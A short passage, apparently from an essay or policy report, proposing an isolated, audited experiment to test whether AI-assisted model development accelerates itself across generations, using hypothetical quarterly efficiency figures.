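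That experiment would measure the strength of the loop at one moment. To test whether the acceleration sustains itself, a company could set up a separate group with fixed staff and computing power for several generations of models. The group would use only its own models, each of which would help develop the next. If efficiency rose by 30 per cent in the first three months, gains of 35 and then 41 per cent over the next two quarters would show that the group was accelerating without additional inputs. Gains of 26 and then 22 per cent would show that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, even if AI was doing nearly all the work. Auditors would need to confirm that the group did not borrow ideas or models from the rest of the company, since even one outside breakthrough could make a weakening loop look like an accelerating one.
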